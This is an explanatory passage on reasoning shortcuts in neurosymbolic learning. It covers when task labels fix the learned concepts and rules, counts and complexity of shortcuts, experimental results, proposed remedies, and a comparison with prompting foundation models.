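Bortolotti and colleagues developed a theory that can be applied before training. For a given task and training set, it helps determine whether a system that gets every task label right must also have learned the right concepts and rules. A confusion matrix can show that a network has merged two digits, but only after training and with labelled images.

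### From images to maps between concepts

There are too many possible perception functions to list, so Bortolotti and colleagues describe a network by a map α, which takes each true concept to the network's average output over all images of that concept. If the network assigns symbol 2 to every picture of a 7, then α(7) is symbol 2. If it assigns symbol 2 to 60% of these pictures and symbol 5 to the rest, α(7) is a 60/40 mixture. They call α deterministic if it maps every concept to a single symbol.

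A second map, β, takes the learned symbols to a label, and β* is the true rule. For two digits d1 and d2, a deterministic system gets every training label right if

```
β( α(d1), α(d2) )  =  β*( d1, d2 )      for every pair in the training data
```

The system has the intended semantics if it differs from the truth only in how it names and orders the concepts:

```
α(d)  =  ψ( P(d) )
β(c)  =  β*( P⁻¹( ψ⁻¹(c) ) )
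```

Here d is the list of true concepts and c is the list of learned ones. P reorders the concepts, and ψ renames each concept's values without giving any two the same name. The learned rule β undoes both changes and then applies the true rule. A system that reads every digit n as 9 − n and uses a table adjusted for that renaming meets this definition. It also gives the right label for combinations that never appeared in training, because β agrees with the true rule on every combination.

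A reasoning shortcut occurs when the rules are fixed and correct and the system gets all the training labels right, but α doesn't map every concept to itself. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network reports a red light whenever it sees either, the car still always makes the right decision. Suppose the designer then lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The car may now drive towards pedestrians, because the network reports them as red lights.

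A scene can contain only a pedestrian, only a red light, both, or neither. The network has to classify "neither" correctly, but it can classify each of the other three scenes as any of those three. Even this small rule therefore allows 3³ = 27 maps with perfect decisions, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

In a joint reasoning shortcut, a system that learns both the concepts and the rules gets all the training labels right, but α and β together lack the intended semantics. The concepts, the rules, or both may be wrong.

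### Odd or even

Bortolotti and colleagues' main example is a variant of MNIST addition in which the label gives only whether the sum of the two digits is odd or even. A system can get every label right by reading each even digit as 0 and each odd digit as 1, without ever distinguishing a 3 from a 7.

If some pairs are missing from training, the rule can be wrong too. Suppose the training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A system could then read each digit's parity and subtract the second from the first:

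| First digit | Second digit | In training? | Learned answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | yes | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| odd | odd | yes | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| odd | even | yes | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| even | odd | no | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |

The system is right on all the training pairs and wrong on all the pairs missing from training, so a test set that lacks the same pairs wouldn't reveal the error.

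### Counting the solutions for three digits

With only the digits 0, 1 and 2, this task is small enough to count the possibilities by hand. Assume the same network reads both images, it has three symbols, and all nine pairs appear in training. There are 3³ = 27 deterministic maps from digits to symbols.

With the true rule fixed, a map fits if it preserves the parity of every digit or reverses the parity of every digit. Six maps do this:

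| 0 is read as | 1 is read as | 2 is read as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | correct |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 2 swapped |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 2 merged |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 and 2 merged |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 2 merged, parity reversed |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 and 2 merged, parity reversed |

Five of the six are reasoning shortcuts.

Now suppose that the system also learns the rule, as a table with nine cells that each contain "odd" or "even". There are 2⁹ = 512 tables, and so 27 × 512 = 13,824 pairs of a map and a table. The pairs that fit the labels fall into two groups:

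- Six maps give each digit its own symbol. The nine training pairs then fill nine different cells, so exactly one table fits each map. These six solutions all have the intended semantics.
- Six maps merge 0 and 2 but keep 1 separate. They use only two symbols and therefore only four cells. The other five cells can contain anything, so 2⁵ = 32 tables fit each map, for a total of 192 solutions. None of them has the intended semantics.

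The remaining 15 maps merge 1 with an even digit and fit no table, because one cell would have to contain both "odd" and "even". Of the 198 pairs that fit, six are intended and 192 are joint reasoning shortcuts.

Swapping 0 and 2 is a shortcut only when the rule is fixed, because the designer has already decided that symbol 2 stands for the digit 2. The symbols in a learned rule have no names during training, and a person can assign them afterwards.

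Missing digit pairs make the problem worse. If 0 followed by 1 and 2 followed by 1 never appear in training, the number of solutions that fit rises from 198 to 408, and still only six are intended. In 18 of the new solutions, the network distinguishes all three digits, but the table is wrong for at least one of the missing pairs. When the rule is fixed, the same gap makes no difference, because the sum doesn't depend on the order of the digits and the reversed pairs do appear in training.

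The number of joint shortcuts also depends on which concepts one regards as the true ones. If the true concepts were only "odd" and "even", the solution that reads parity would be the intended one, and training on all pairs would leave no shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that finer concepts can increase the number of joint shortcuts and coarser ones can reduce it. Whether a trained system has learned a shortcut therefore depends partly on what the designer wanted the symbols to mean.

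### How fast the number grows

The same calculation works for more digits:

| Digits | Shortcuts, rule fixed | Joint shortcuts, rule learned | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 5 | 192 | 6 |
| 0 to 3 | 31 | 55,296 | 60 |
| 0 to 4 | 179 | about 58 million | 740 |
| 0 to 9 | about 20 million | about 9 × 10³¹ | about 830 million |

Bortolotti and colleagues counted the solutions with software, partly by approximation, and found about twice as many, which would result if they also allowed the two learned concepts to swap. They report 64 shortcuts with the rule fixed and about 100,000 with the rule learned for digits from 0 to 4, but these figures match the calculation for four digits, 0 to 3. For five digits, they list about 370 with the rule fixed and about 116 million with the rule learned.

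The numbers in the third column are so large mostly because they count tables that differ only in cells the system never uses. Such tables behave identically on every image, provided that the network always reads each digit the same way, so the last column counts them as one. By that count, learning the rule for all ten digits multiplies the number of shortcuts by about 40, which is still a large increase but much smaller than the third column suggests.

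Neither count is a probability. Training doesn't pick a solution at random, and a strong tendency towards one kind of solution could make a single shortcut more likely than all the others combined. Whether the count is zero matters most for the theory.

### Why ordinary addition is safe

If the label is the sum itself and all 100 pairs appear in training, the count is zero. Suppose the network gave 3 and 5 the same symbol. The pairs (3, 3) and (5, 3) would then share a cell of the table, which would have to contain both 6 and 8. The same conflict arises for any two digits, so no two can share a symbol. With ten symbols for ten digits, each digit must have its own, and each cell then receives exactly one sum. There are 10! solutions, about 3.6 million, which differ only in the names of the symbols.

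This argument gives a test for any task where one network reads all the images, there are as many symbols as concept values, and the rule is an unrestricted table. The labels fix the meaning if every combination of values appears in training and merging any two values would put two different labels in the same cell of the table. For two digits, this means checking 45 possible mergers.

| Label for two digits | Digits that could share a symbol |
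|---|---|
| the sum | none |
| the larger digit | none |
| whether the digits are equal | none |
| whether the sum is odd | any two even digits, or any two odd digits |
| whether both digits are 0 | any two digits from 1 to 9 |

A yes-or-no label can be enough to determine how the system groups images. If each label records only whether two digits are equal, the system has to sort the images into ten classes, but the labels don't indicate which class contains the 4s.

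Whether the labels fix the concepts can also depend on whether the same network reads every input position. In the Even9Plus task, the label is either the second digit or the second digit plus nine, depending on whether the first digit is even or odd. A single network for both positions has to distinguish all ten digits, because any of them can appear second. If each position had its own network, the first network would only need to tell even digits from odd ones.

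In addition tasks, the sums no longer fix what the digits mean if too many digit pairs are missing from the training data. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, analyse a version that uses the digits 0 to 4 but only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Even with the rule for addition fixed, two wrong readings fit these sums. In one, the network reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. In the other, it reads them as 4, 1 and 2.

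If the rule is a table, one missing pair breaks the guarantee, because that pair's cell could contain any of 19 sums and only one is correct. A rule built from background knowledge, such as "A plus B", also covers the missing pair. Limiting the form of the rules can therefore remove joint shortcuts as well as speed up the search.

### A guarantee for systems that get every label right

The counts above leave out networks that read the same digit in different ways on different images, or that split their probability between two symbols. The identifiability theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues extends the conclusion to these cases. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, then every system that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics. The theorem makes three assumptions:

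- **Invertibility:** each input determines its true concepts, so a good enough network could always recognise them.
- **Deterministic knowledge:** the true concepts determine the label.
- **Extremality:** if two symbols lead to different labels, a mixture of the two produces a less confident answer than the more confident of the two symbols alone.

To illustrate extremality, suppose one symbol makes the label "odd" certain and another makes "even" certain. A system that adds up probabilities, such as DeepProbLog, turns a 60/40 mixture of these symbols into a 60% probability of "odd". Either symbol alone would give its label a probability of 100%, so the system can't gain anything by mixing them.

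The theorem is easiest to understand for a system that reads images one at a time, adds up probabilities and has ten symbols for ten digits. Under the first two assumptions, a perfect system can give every label a probability of 1, so the best fit must do the same. By extremality, every reading with nonzero probability must lead to the right label, because a reading that led to another label would lower the total below 1.

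Now suppose the network assigns symbol 2 to some pictures of a 7 and symbol 5 to others. Choosing one symbol for each digit from those the network uses for it gives a deterministic map that fits all the labels. Since the task has no deterministic shortcuts, this map can't merge any digits. If we choose symbol 2 for the 7, the other nine digits must therefore take the other nine symbols, including symbol 5. Switching the 7 to symbol 5 and keeping the other choices gives another map that fits all the labels, but this one merges the 7 with another digit. This contradicts the assumption that there are no deterministic shortcuts, so the network must use exactly one symbol for each digit.

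The guarantee for addition depends partly on the network processing one image at a time. If it processed both images together, it could treat the 100 pairs of digits as separate items and shuffle them in any way, and the table could undo the shuffle. Almost none of these solutions would represent the two digits as separate concepts, so the count of joint shortcuts would not be zero. The protection against programs that merely copy the answer also comes partly from the network's design.

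### Where the assumptions fail

Invertibility fails whenever an image is ambiguous. A badly written 1 may look exactly like a 7, and a parked van may hide a pedestrian. The best possible system should then be uncertain, so the argument that every label must have a probability of 1 no longer applies.

The assumption of deterministic knowledge fails if people label the same situation differently, for example if one driver stops at a yellow light and another doesn't. It also fails if the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, a police officer may wave cars through a red light, and if "police officer" isn't one of the concepts, identical concept values will sometimes have different labels. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that these two assumptions limit the theory and are not straightforward to relax.

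Whether extremality holds depends on the reasoning function. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that it holds for systems that reason with probabilities, and they show that DSL takes the same form at test time. It may not hold for concept bottleneck networks, which compute the answer from the middle layer using ordinary weights. Such a network could represent a 7 as an even mixture of two symbols, and its later layers could treat this mixture as an eleventh symbol with its own meaning. Bortolotti and colleagues show that extremality holds if the weights are extreme enough to make almost every answer certain, but training isn't guaranteed to produce such weights.

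The theorem also concerns the best possible fit to all the data the task could produce, not to a finite training set. In Gao and Jiang's experiment with cats and birds, only the correct map from the two animals to the two symbols fitted the counts, so by the theory's standard there were no shortcuts. Yet nearly every trained model mislabelled some photographs, because it could label each photograph separately. With more photographs in more combinations, fewer such errors would fit the counts, but the theorem does not give the number needed.

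Even with unlimited data, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that training finds the best fit. Meta_Abd and NSIL both got stuck in some runs on addition, where the labels rule out every joint shortcut. Conversely, a system won't necessarily learn a shortcut when a task has them, so experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

### How hard is it to check a task for shortcuts?

The test for mergers is quick for ten digits and an unrestricted table. But the table grows exponentially with the number of images, and most designers write their rules in a more compact form. Takemura and colleagues examined how hard the test is when the rules are given as a set of constraints.

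In one example, a network has to assign the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four items, using each value once. The first and last items must add up to 3, and so must the two middle items. The intended assignment is 0, 1, 2, 3, but seven others also fit, such as 0, 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2, 0. The two constraints share no items, so the network can swap the values in one pair without affecting the other. If the network is told that the second item is 1, only two assignments remain.

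Takemura and colleagues prove that in a task without shortcuts, swapping any two values must break a constraint, but a task can pass this test and still have shortcuts. Suppose three items have the values 0, 1 and 2, and each item must be one higher than the item before it, with 0 following 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit. Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, but replacing each value with the next one doesn't.

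A complete check can therefore require a search through all possible assignments, and Takemura and colleagues prove three results about its difficulty:

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a task is free of shortcuts | coNP-complete |
| Count the shortcuts | #P-complete |
| Find the smallest set of extra constraints, from a given list, that removes all shortcuts | NP-hard |

The first result means that a single wrong assignment proves that a task has shortcuts, and this proof can be checked quickly. For tasks without shortcuts, no equally short proof is known that works in every case. Takemura and colleagues show that the problem is this hard by translating any logical formula into a set of constraints in which each way of making the formula true becomes a shortcut. A fast method for ruling out shortcuts could therefore also quickly prove that a formula can never be true,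 and no fast method for that is known. By the same translation, counting shortcuts is as hard as counting the ways to make a formula true.

These results describe the worst case. Takemura and colleagues also wrote the check as an answer set program, so that a solver could search for any assignment other than the intended one. On eight benchmark tasks with up to 21 items, each search took about half a second or less. However, the solver stopped after 10,000 solutions, and for the four tasks without handwritten digits, the constraints came from only two to eight artificial examples. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so a finding of no shortcuts would also hold for the full training data, but the full data may rule out some of the more than 10,000 shortcuts found in two driving tasks.

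The first two results and the guarantees for the answer set program cover only assignments that use each value exactly once, which excludes concept collapse. In the task with four sums, the solver found no shortcuts under this restriction, but it found both wrong readings when values could repeat. In the parity task with three digits and a fixed rule, the restriction would hide four of the five shortcuts. A designer who wants to rule out collapse has to run the check without the restriction, which the program also allows.

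Takemura and colleagues assume that the rules are known. When a system also learns its rules, a complete check must cover every program the designer allows, combined with every way of reading the images.

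## How often do wrong concepts and rules appear, and can they be prevented?

Bortolotti and colleagues measured how often systems learn the wrong concepts and rules by training six systems on tasks whose true concepts are known. The systems received only task labels, and the researchers scored the learned concepts and rules separately from the systems' answers.

### Separate scores for answers, concepts and rules

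| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Label F1 | the system's answers with the true task labels |
| Concept F1 | the network's symbols with the true concepts, after the best one-to-one matching between them |
| Rule F1 | the answers that the learned rules give for the true concepts with the true task labels |
| Concept collapse | the number of symbols in use with the number of true concept values |

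The F1 scores are averages over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one, and the best value is 1. Concept collapse is 1 − p/m, where p is the number of symbols the network uses and m is the number of concept values. The best value is 0, and a network that uses two symbols for ten digits has a collapse of 0.8.

The table shows averages over five runs for digit addition and for the task where the label is only whether the sum is odd or even. All 100 pairs of digits appeared in training for both tasks.

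| System | Addition: labels | Addition: concepts | Addition: rules | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: rules | Parity: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, correct rules given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – | 0.36 |
| DSL | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| DSL variant with probabilities | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Concept bottleneck network | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
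| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

On addition, where the labels determine the concepts, DSL learned both the digits and the addition table. On parity, its answers were nearly as accurate, but its concepts and rules were much worse.

DSL's scores on parity are what one would expect if it gave all even digits one symbol and all odd digits another. The best matching can then pair only one even digit and one odd digit with a symbol. Each of these two digits has a recall of 1 and a precision of one fifth, which gives an F1 of 0.33. The other eight digits score 0, so the average is 0.07. With two symbols, DSL uses only four of the table's 100 cells. The other 96 can contain anything, so a rule F1 of about 0.5 is no better than chance. The standard deviation of the concept score was only 0.01, so this was the usual result.

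Correct rules helped, but DeepProbLog still used only about six of the ten symbols on average, and its concept F1 was 0.43.

The self-explaining network, which calculates new weights for each input and so has no general rule, used all ten symbols but still reached only 0.49. Concept collapse counts a symbol as used even if it appears for only one image, so a high value clearly indicates merged concepts, but a low value doesn't mean the concepts are right.

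### Scenes of objects and real traffic

Bortolotti and colleagues also used CLEVR scenes with two to four objects. Each scene belonged to one of three classes, defined by the objects it contained, such as a large cube and a large cylinder. A pretrained detector found the objects, and the systems had to learn each object's shape, colour, material and size.

| System | Labels | Concepts | Rules | Collapse |
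|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, correct rules given | 0.99 | 0.25 | – | 0.57 |
| DSL variant with probabilities | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Concept bottleneck network | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The answers were almost perfect, but the concepts were poor even with the correct rules, partly because the three classes depend on very little information about the objects. Their definitions mention only two of the eight colours, blue and yellow, so a network can merge the other six without getting any answers wrong. The learned rules failed almost completely on 100 random combinations of true concepts.

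The results on real driving images are harder to interpret. On this task, which has 21 concepts and four possible actions, the concept bottleneck network scored 0.62 on labels, 0.43 on concepts and 0.42 on rules. With so many wrong answers, some of the concept errors probably come from ordinary difficulty with the images rather than from shortcuts.

### What happens on new combinations

A model's answers can't reveal a shortcut as long as the test data resemble the training data. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore trained the concept bottleneck network on the parity task without any pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. In some versions, they added concept labels for all the images or supervised the rules directly by training the rule layer on the true digits paired with the right answers.

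| Extra supervision | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, new pairs | Rules, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Rules | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Concepts and rules | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Without extra supervision, the network's score fell from 0.99 to 0.01 on the new pairs, much worse than random guessing. These pairs all have an odd sum, so the network must have called nearly all of them even.

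Concept labels alone were not enough, because a network that recognises every digit can still learn a rule that is wrong for pairs it wasn't trained on. Only supervising both the concepts and the rule restored the label score to 0.97. Even then, the rule score had a standard deviation of 0.27 over the five runs, so full supervision didn't reliably produce the right rule.

### Remedies tested with learned rules

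Parity labels can't distinguish a 3 from a 7, so a remedy has to use another source of information, such as the appearance of the images, extra labels or other tasks.

**Processing each input separately.** If one network reads both images together, there are 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, ways to map pairs of digits to pairs of symbols. If it reads one image at a time, there are only 10¹⁰ ways to map digits to symbols. Bortolotti and colleagues used separate processing in all their experiments, so they did not measure how much it helps. The parity results show that separate processing isn't sufficient.

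Reconstruction is meant to prevent wrong concepts by making a second network redraw the image from the symbol and some additional numbers that describe the handwriting. If 3 and 7 share a symbol, redrawing them should be harder. But reconstruction didn't improve the concepts or rules of the concept bottleneck network on parity, possibly because the additional numbers can also encode which digit to draw. The known guarantee for this method assumes that they describe only style.

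An **entropy penalty** encourages the network to use all its symbols equally often. On the parity task, it made no difference to the quality of the concepts or rules. A network can satisfy the penalty there by dividing pictures of even digits among five symbols in any way, such as by line thickness.

On addition, however, a small entropy term helped a lot. Without it, the concept bottleneck network still scored 0.98 on labels, but its concept F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.74 and its rule F1 from 1.00 to 0.37. The theorem's guarantee may not hold for this kind of network. The entropy term seems to help training find the right solution when the labels already determine it, but it can't supply information that the labels lack.

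**Contrastive learning** makes altered copies of each image by cropping and blurring it, then trains the network to give the copies similar symbols and to distinguish them from other images. Of the three methods that use no extra labels, only this one reduced concept collapse on parity. It didn't raise the concept or rule scores, even when combined with reconstruction and entropy. The network used more symbols, but they still didn't correspond to digits.

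**Concept labels.** Bortolotti and colleagues added labels for two more digits at a time, and all the scores improved as they added more. Labelling is the most direct remedy, but it gives up the aim of learning without concept labels. It also leaves the rules uncertain for missing combinations, as the test on new pairs showed.

Rule supervision, which feeds true concepts into the rule layer, had little effect on its own. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest this is because parity and CLEVR have shortcuts even when the rules are correct. That explains the poor concepts but not the score of 0.01 on new pairs, since a system with the correct parity rule would label those pairs correctly even with a shortcut. The network evidently didn't learn the correct rule, as its rule score of 0.58 on new pairs also suggests. On CLEVR, the researchers could supervise only a sample of the possible combinations,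 and the rules didn't generalise to the rest.

Training a system on several tasks that use the same concepts can help prevent it from learning wrong ones. Suppose a system has to report whether the sum of two digits is odd and whether the first digit is above 4. The first task separates even from odd digits, and the second separates low from high ones. Together they require at least four symbols, for the groups {0, 2, 4}, {1, 3}, {6, 8} and {5, 7, 9}. Each further task can split these groups again. Bortolotti and colleagues recommend this remedy on theoretical grounds and note that suitable tasks may be hard to find. The best evidence with learned rules comes from Tang and Ellis, whose system succeeded more often with 500 formulas than with one but still failed in most runs. Some of these failures may have come from problems in training rather than from shortcuts.

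### Prototypes from a handful of labels

Most of the newer proposals assume that the rules are fixed and correct. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, the starting point is a single labelled image for each concept. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. The point for the labelled image becomes the concept's prototype, or the average point if there are several labelled images. The probability of a concept depends on the squared distance to its prototype:

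```
P(concept c)  =  exp(−distance to c, squared)  /  sum of the same term over all concepts
```

If the squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. When the rules reject a prediction, training moves the image's point mainly toward or away from the prototypes already close to it. An image of a 7 therefore tends to stay near the prototype for 7, unless the rules give a strong reason to move it.

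Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested this on a version of digit addition with many pairs missing, using DeepProbLog with the correct rules.

| Remedy | Concept F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.01 |
| Labels for every image of a 4 or a 9 | 0.01 |
| All three together | 0.98 |
| Pretraining on one labelled image per digit and altered copies | 0.55 |
| Prototypes from one labelled image per digit | 0.96 |

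The prototypes needed far fewer labels than the combination of three remedies, and with the same labels, they gave much better results than pretraining. They also worked with three other ways of building rules into the training. On simple coloured shapes, though, pretraining was almost as good (0.91, compared with 0.94 for prototypes).

The method depends on having a labelled example of every concept. On the coloured shapes, concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled image and to 0.42 when two had none. On real driving images, 126 images with full concept labels raised concept F1 only from 0.08 to 0.16, with large variation between runs.

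Nobody has shown that prototypes work when the rules are learned too. Prototypes could plausibly fix the concepts, but they add no information about how the rules should handle combinations missing from the training data.

### Using the similarity of images

CLIPPER, a method from *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026), needs no concept labels. It assumes that images with similar internal representations show the same thing. Suppose one pair of digits adds up to 8 and another adds up to 2. The first digit of the second pair can only be 0, 1 or 2. If the first images of both pairs have similar representations, CLIPPER assumes that the first digit of the first pair is also 0, 1 or 2, which reduces that pair's possible readings from nine to three. Images with similar representations can belong to different classes, so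 CLIPPER chooses which readings to discard so that every example keeps at least one.

Across 16 benchmarks, CLIPPER raised the accuracy of three existing systems, all with fixed rules, by up to 48%, 53% and 8%. It would not help with the parity task, because every digit is possible in either position whatever the label, so similarity can never rule out a reading.

### Rules as matrices

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) examined whether how a system calculates with fixed rules affects the shortcuts it learns. They write the rules as a matrix in which each column stands for one statement, such as "the images show a 2 and a 3", or its negation. A broken rule then produces a training signal for the statements involved.

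One of their tests had labels for every digit except 6. The systems had to learn 6 from a rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A system that never reads an upside-down image as a 9 satisfies this rule without learning anything about 6. Semantic Loss, a common method that penalises predictions for breaking the rules, avoided the 9 in 100% of cases and recognised none of the sixes. DeepProbLog and NeurASP also recognised none, while the matrix method recognised 92.3% and DeepStochLog 97.7%.

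Their second test was the ambiguous addition task that Takemura and colleagues also analysed, with only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The matrix method got only 41.1% of digits right. Takemura and Inoue then added sums to the training data:

| Sums in training | Matrix method | NeurASP with listed pairs | NeurASP with the rule for addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 41.1% | 41.1% | 41.0% |
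| Plus 0 + 2 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 41.1% |
| Plus 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

In principle, 0 + 2 is enough to remove the ambiguity. The sum 0 + 0 identifies the zeros, so 0 + 2 identifies the twos, and the other two sums then identify 3 and 4. In practice, two of the three methods, DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss, didn't learn the digits even with all seven sums, so the training method matters as well as the data.

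The listed pairs also contain more information than the rule for addition does. In the encoding that Takemura and Inoue describe, the sum 5 stands only for a 2 followed by a 3, so it is close to a concept label. The experiment is good evidence that collecting more varied combinations helps, but weaker evidence that the matrices do.

### Facts that make some readings less likely

A designer may know facts about the concepts that the task labels don't reveal, such as that a traffic light is rarely red and green at once. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses such facts to lower the probability of a reading of an image without excluding it. If the network gives "red and green" a probability of 0.30 and the penalty is 1, the reading keeps a weight of 0.30 × e⁻¹, or 0.11, before the system rescales all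 the weights. A strict rule would reduce the weight to 0, which could rule out the true reading of some images if the designer is mistaken.

The task rules were fixed in all the experiments. On driving images with six concepts, the soft facts raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.31 to 0.36, compared with 0.46 for full concept labels. Label accuracy was about 77% in each case, so the answers alone would not have shown the difference in concept F1.

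The effect was larger on digit addition, where the concept F1 rose from 0.22 without facts to 0.50. These scores are not comparable with those of Bortolotti and colleagues, because this network could also swap the two digits. When the logic used the most probable reading, it recovered nearly all the concepts in nine of ten runs. But this depended on a fact about the order of the digits that was true only because the researchers had built it into the data. Without that fact, the score fell to 0.26. Song and Hoehndorf also found that a wrong fact that favours a particular shortcut can push the system towards that shortcut.

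### Admitting uncertainty

If the data can't determine what a symbol means, a system can at least avoid being confident about it. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several perception networks that must all give the right answers but are rewarded for disagreeing about the concepts. Where they disagree, their average is uncertain, so a user can see which concepts to check or label first.

In Song and Hoehndorf's driving experiment, BEARS reduced the average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy on concepts to 0.18, from 0.35 with DeepProbLog. It did not improve the concepts themselves, and its concept F1 was slightly lower than DeepProbLog's, at 0.29.

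Bortolotti and colleagues adapted BEARS to learned rules. They trained the first network together with the rules, then froze the rules while training the other networks. On parity, the concept F1 was 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the DSL variant without the additional networks, but the rule F1 was only 0.36. On addition, the label F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.76. This version is limited because all the networks share the first one's rules. If those rules are wrong, the networks can differ in their concepts but not in their rules.

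Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, propose a method for fixed rules that requires less computation and only one network. In the example of the car that stops for pedestrians and red lights, swapping the names of the two concepts never changes the decision. If the network gives a red light a probability of 90% and a pedestrian 5%, averaging over both ways of naming them gives 47.5% for each. The decision stays the same, but the probabilities no longer indicate which of the two is present.

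Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf prove that this averaging never changes the probabilities of the answers. In their experiments with handwritten digits, it matched confidence to accuracy better than an ensemble like BEARS did. The result is exact only if the swap is also a symmetry of the data. If pedestrians and red lights appear in different situations, the averaging may discard information in the data.

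### Checking a learned program

Someone who receives a learned program and its network can test them without retraining anything, apart from the last check below.

1. **Look for concepts that could merge.** If confusing two concept values would leave every training label correct, the labels can't have taught the network the difference, however accurate the system is.
2. **Label a few images of each concept.** For the parity shortcut, one image per digit would be enough, because ten different digits would produce only two symbols. Subtler errors need more images and a full confusion matrix, since a count of the symbols in use can miss merged concepts.
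3. **Record which parts of the program the training data used.** In DSL's parity table, that would be four cells out of 100. A reader should treat the unused cells, or rules that never applied, as guesses.
4. **Run the rules on true concepts.** This separates errors in the rules from errors in perception. It requires someone who knows the right answers, but no images.
5. **Test combinations that were missing from training.** A random test set normally has the same gaps as the training set. The concept bottleneck network would have passed such a test with 0.99.
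6. **Train the system again from different starting points.** If two runs give equally good answers but group the images differently, the data don't fix the concepts or the training is unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence, because DSL's runs on parity agreed closely and were all wrong.

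## Do large pre-trained models make joint training unnecessary?

Joint learners must learn what a 3 looks like from task labels alone. A foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data such as internet text and images, can usually name the digit when prompted. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* argues that this removes most of the reason for training a special perception network. It proposes "neuro-symbolic prompting", in which a foundation model names the symbols and an ordinary program computes the answer from them.

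Such a model may also be less prone to reasoning shortcuts, though Marconato and colleagues consider this benefit plausible rather than guaranteed. They expect pre-training to work like two of the known remedies, concept labels and training on many tasks. In the parity task, for example, a model that learned to recognize digits elsewhere has no need to merge 3 and 7, even though the labels would allow it.

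### Prompting against training

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* compares prompted models with Scallop and ISED, two systems that train neural networks through a human-written program. The table shows the share of correct answers. Qwen stands for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model available in several sizes, given in billions of parameters (B).

| Task | Scallop | ISED | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B | Best prompted model |
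|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 92.3% | 7.5% | 59.5% | 79.0% | 86.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Handwritten formula with three digits | 96.6% | 2.3% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 25.0% | 71.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Family relations in a text (CLUTRR) | 40.0% | – | 56.0% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% (Qwen 72B) |
| Questions about CLEVR scenes | 75.0% | – | 25.0% | 65.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% (Qwen 72B) |
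| Plant species from a leaf | 81.1% | 82.3% | 21.5% | 33.5% | 39.0% | 50.9% (GPT-4o) |

Prompting won on two tasks and lost on three. The paper's main argument rests on the trend from left to right. If larger models keep closing the gap, money spent on training specialized networks brings smaller and smaller returns, which the paper calls the compute pitfall. The trend isn't perfectly regular, since the largest InternVL model, with 78 billion parameters, got none of the formulas right, while a version half its size got 14%. But all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

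The sums also require very accurate perception. A system has to read about 97% of digits correctly to match GPT-4o's 86% on five-digit sums, and about 99.5% to match Scallop's 97.5%. GPT-4o's digit reading would look good in most settings, but it made about six times as many mistakes as Scallop's.

Two details make the comparison less direct. The prompts contained a few labelled examples, such as five digits or nine leaf shapes, so prompting did use some concept labels. A person had also written the program in every case, so the experiment tests only perception, while a joint learner must learn the rules as well.

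### Is the trained network really better where it wins?

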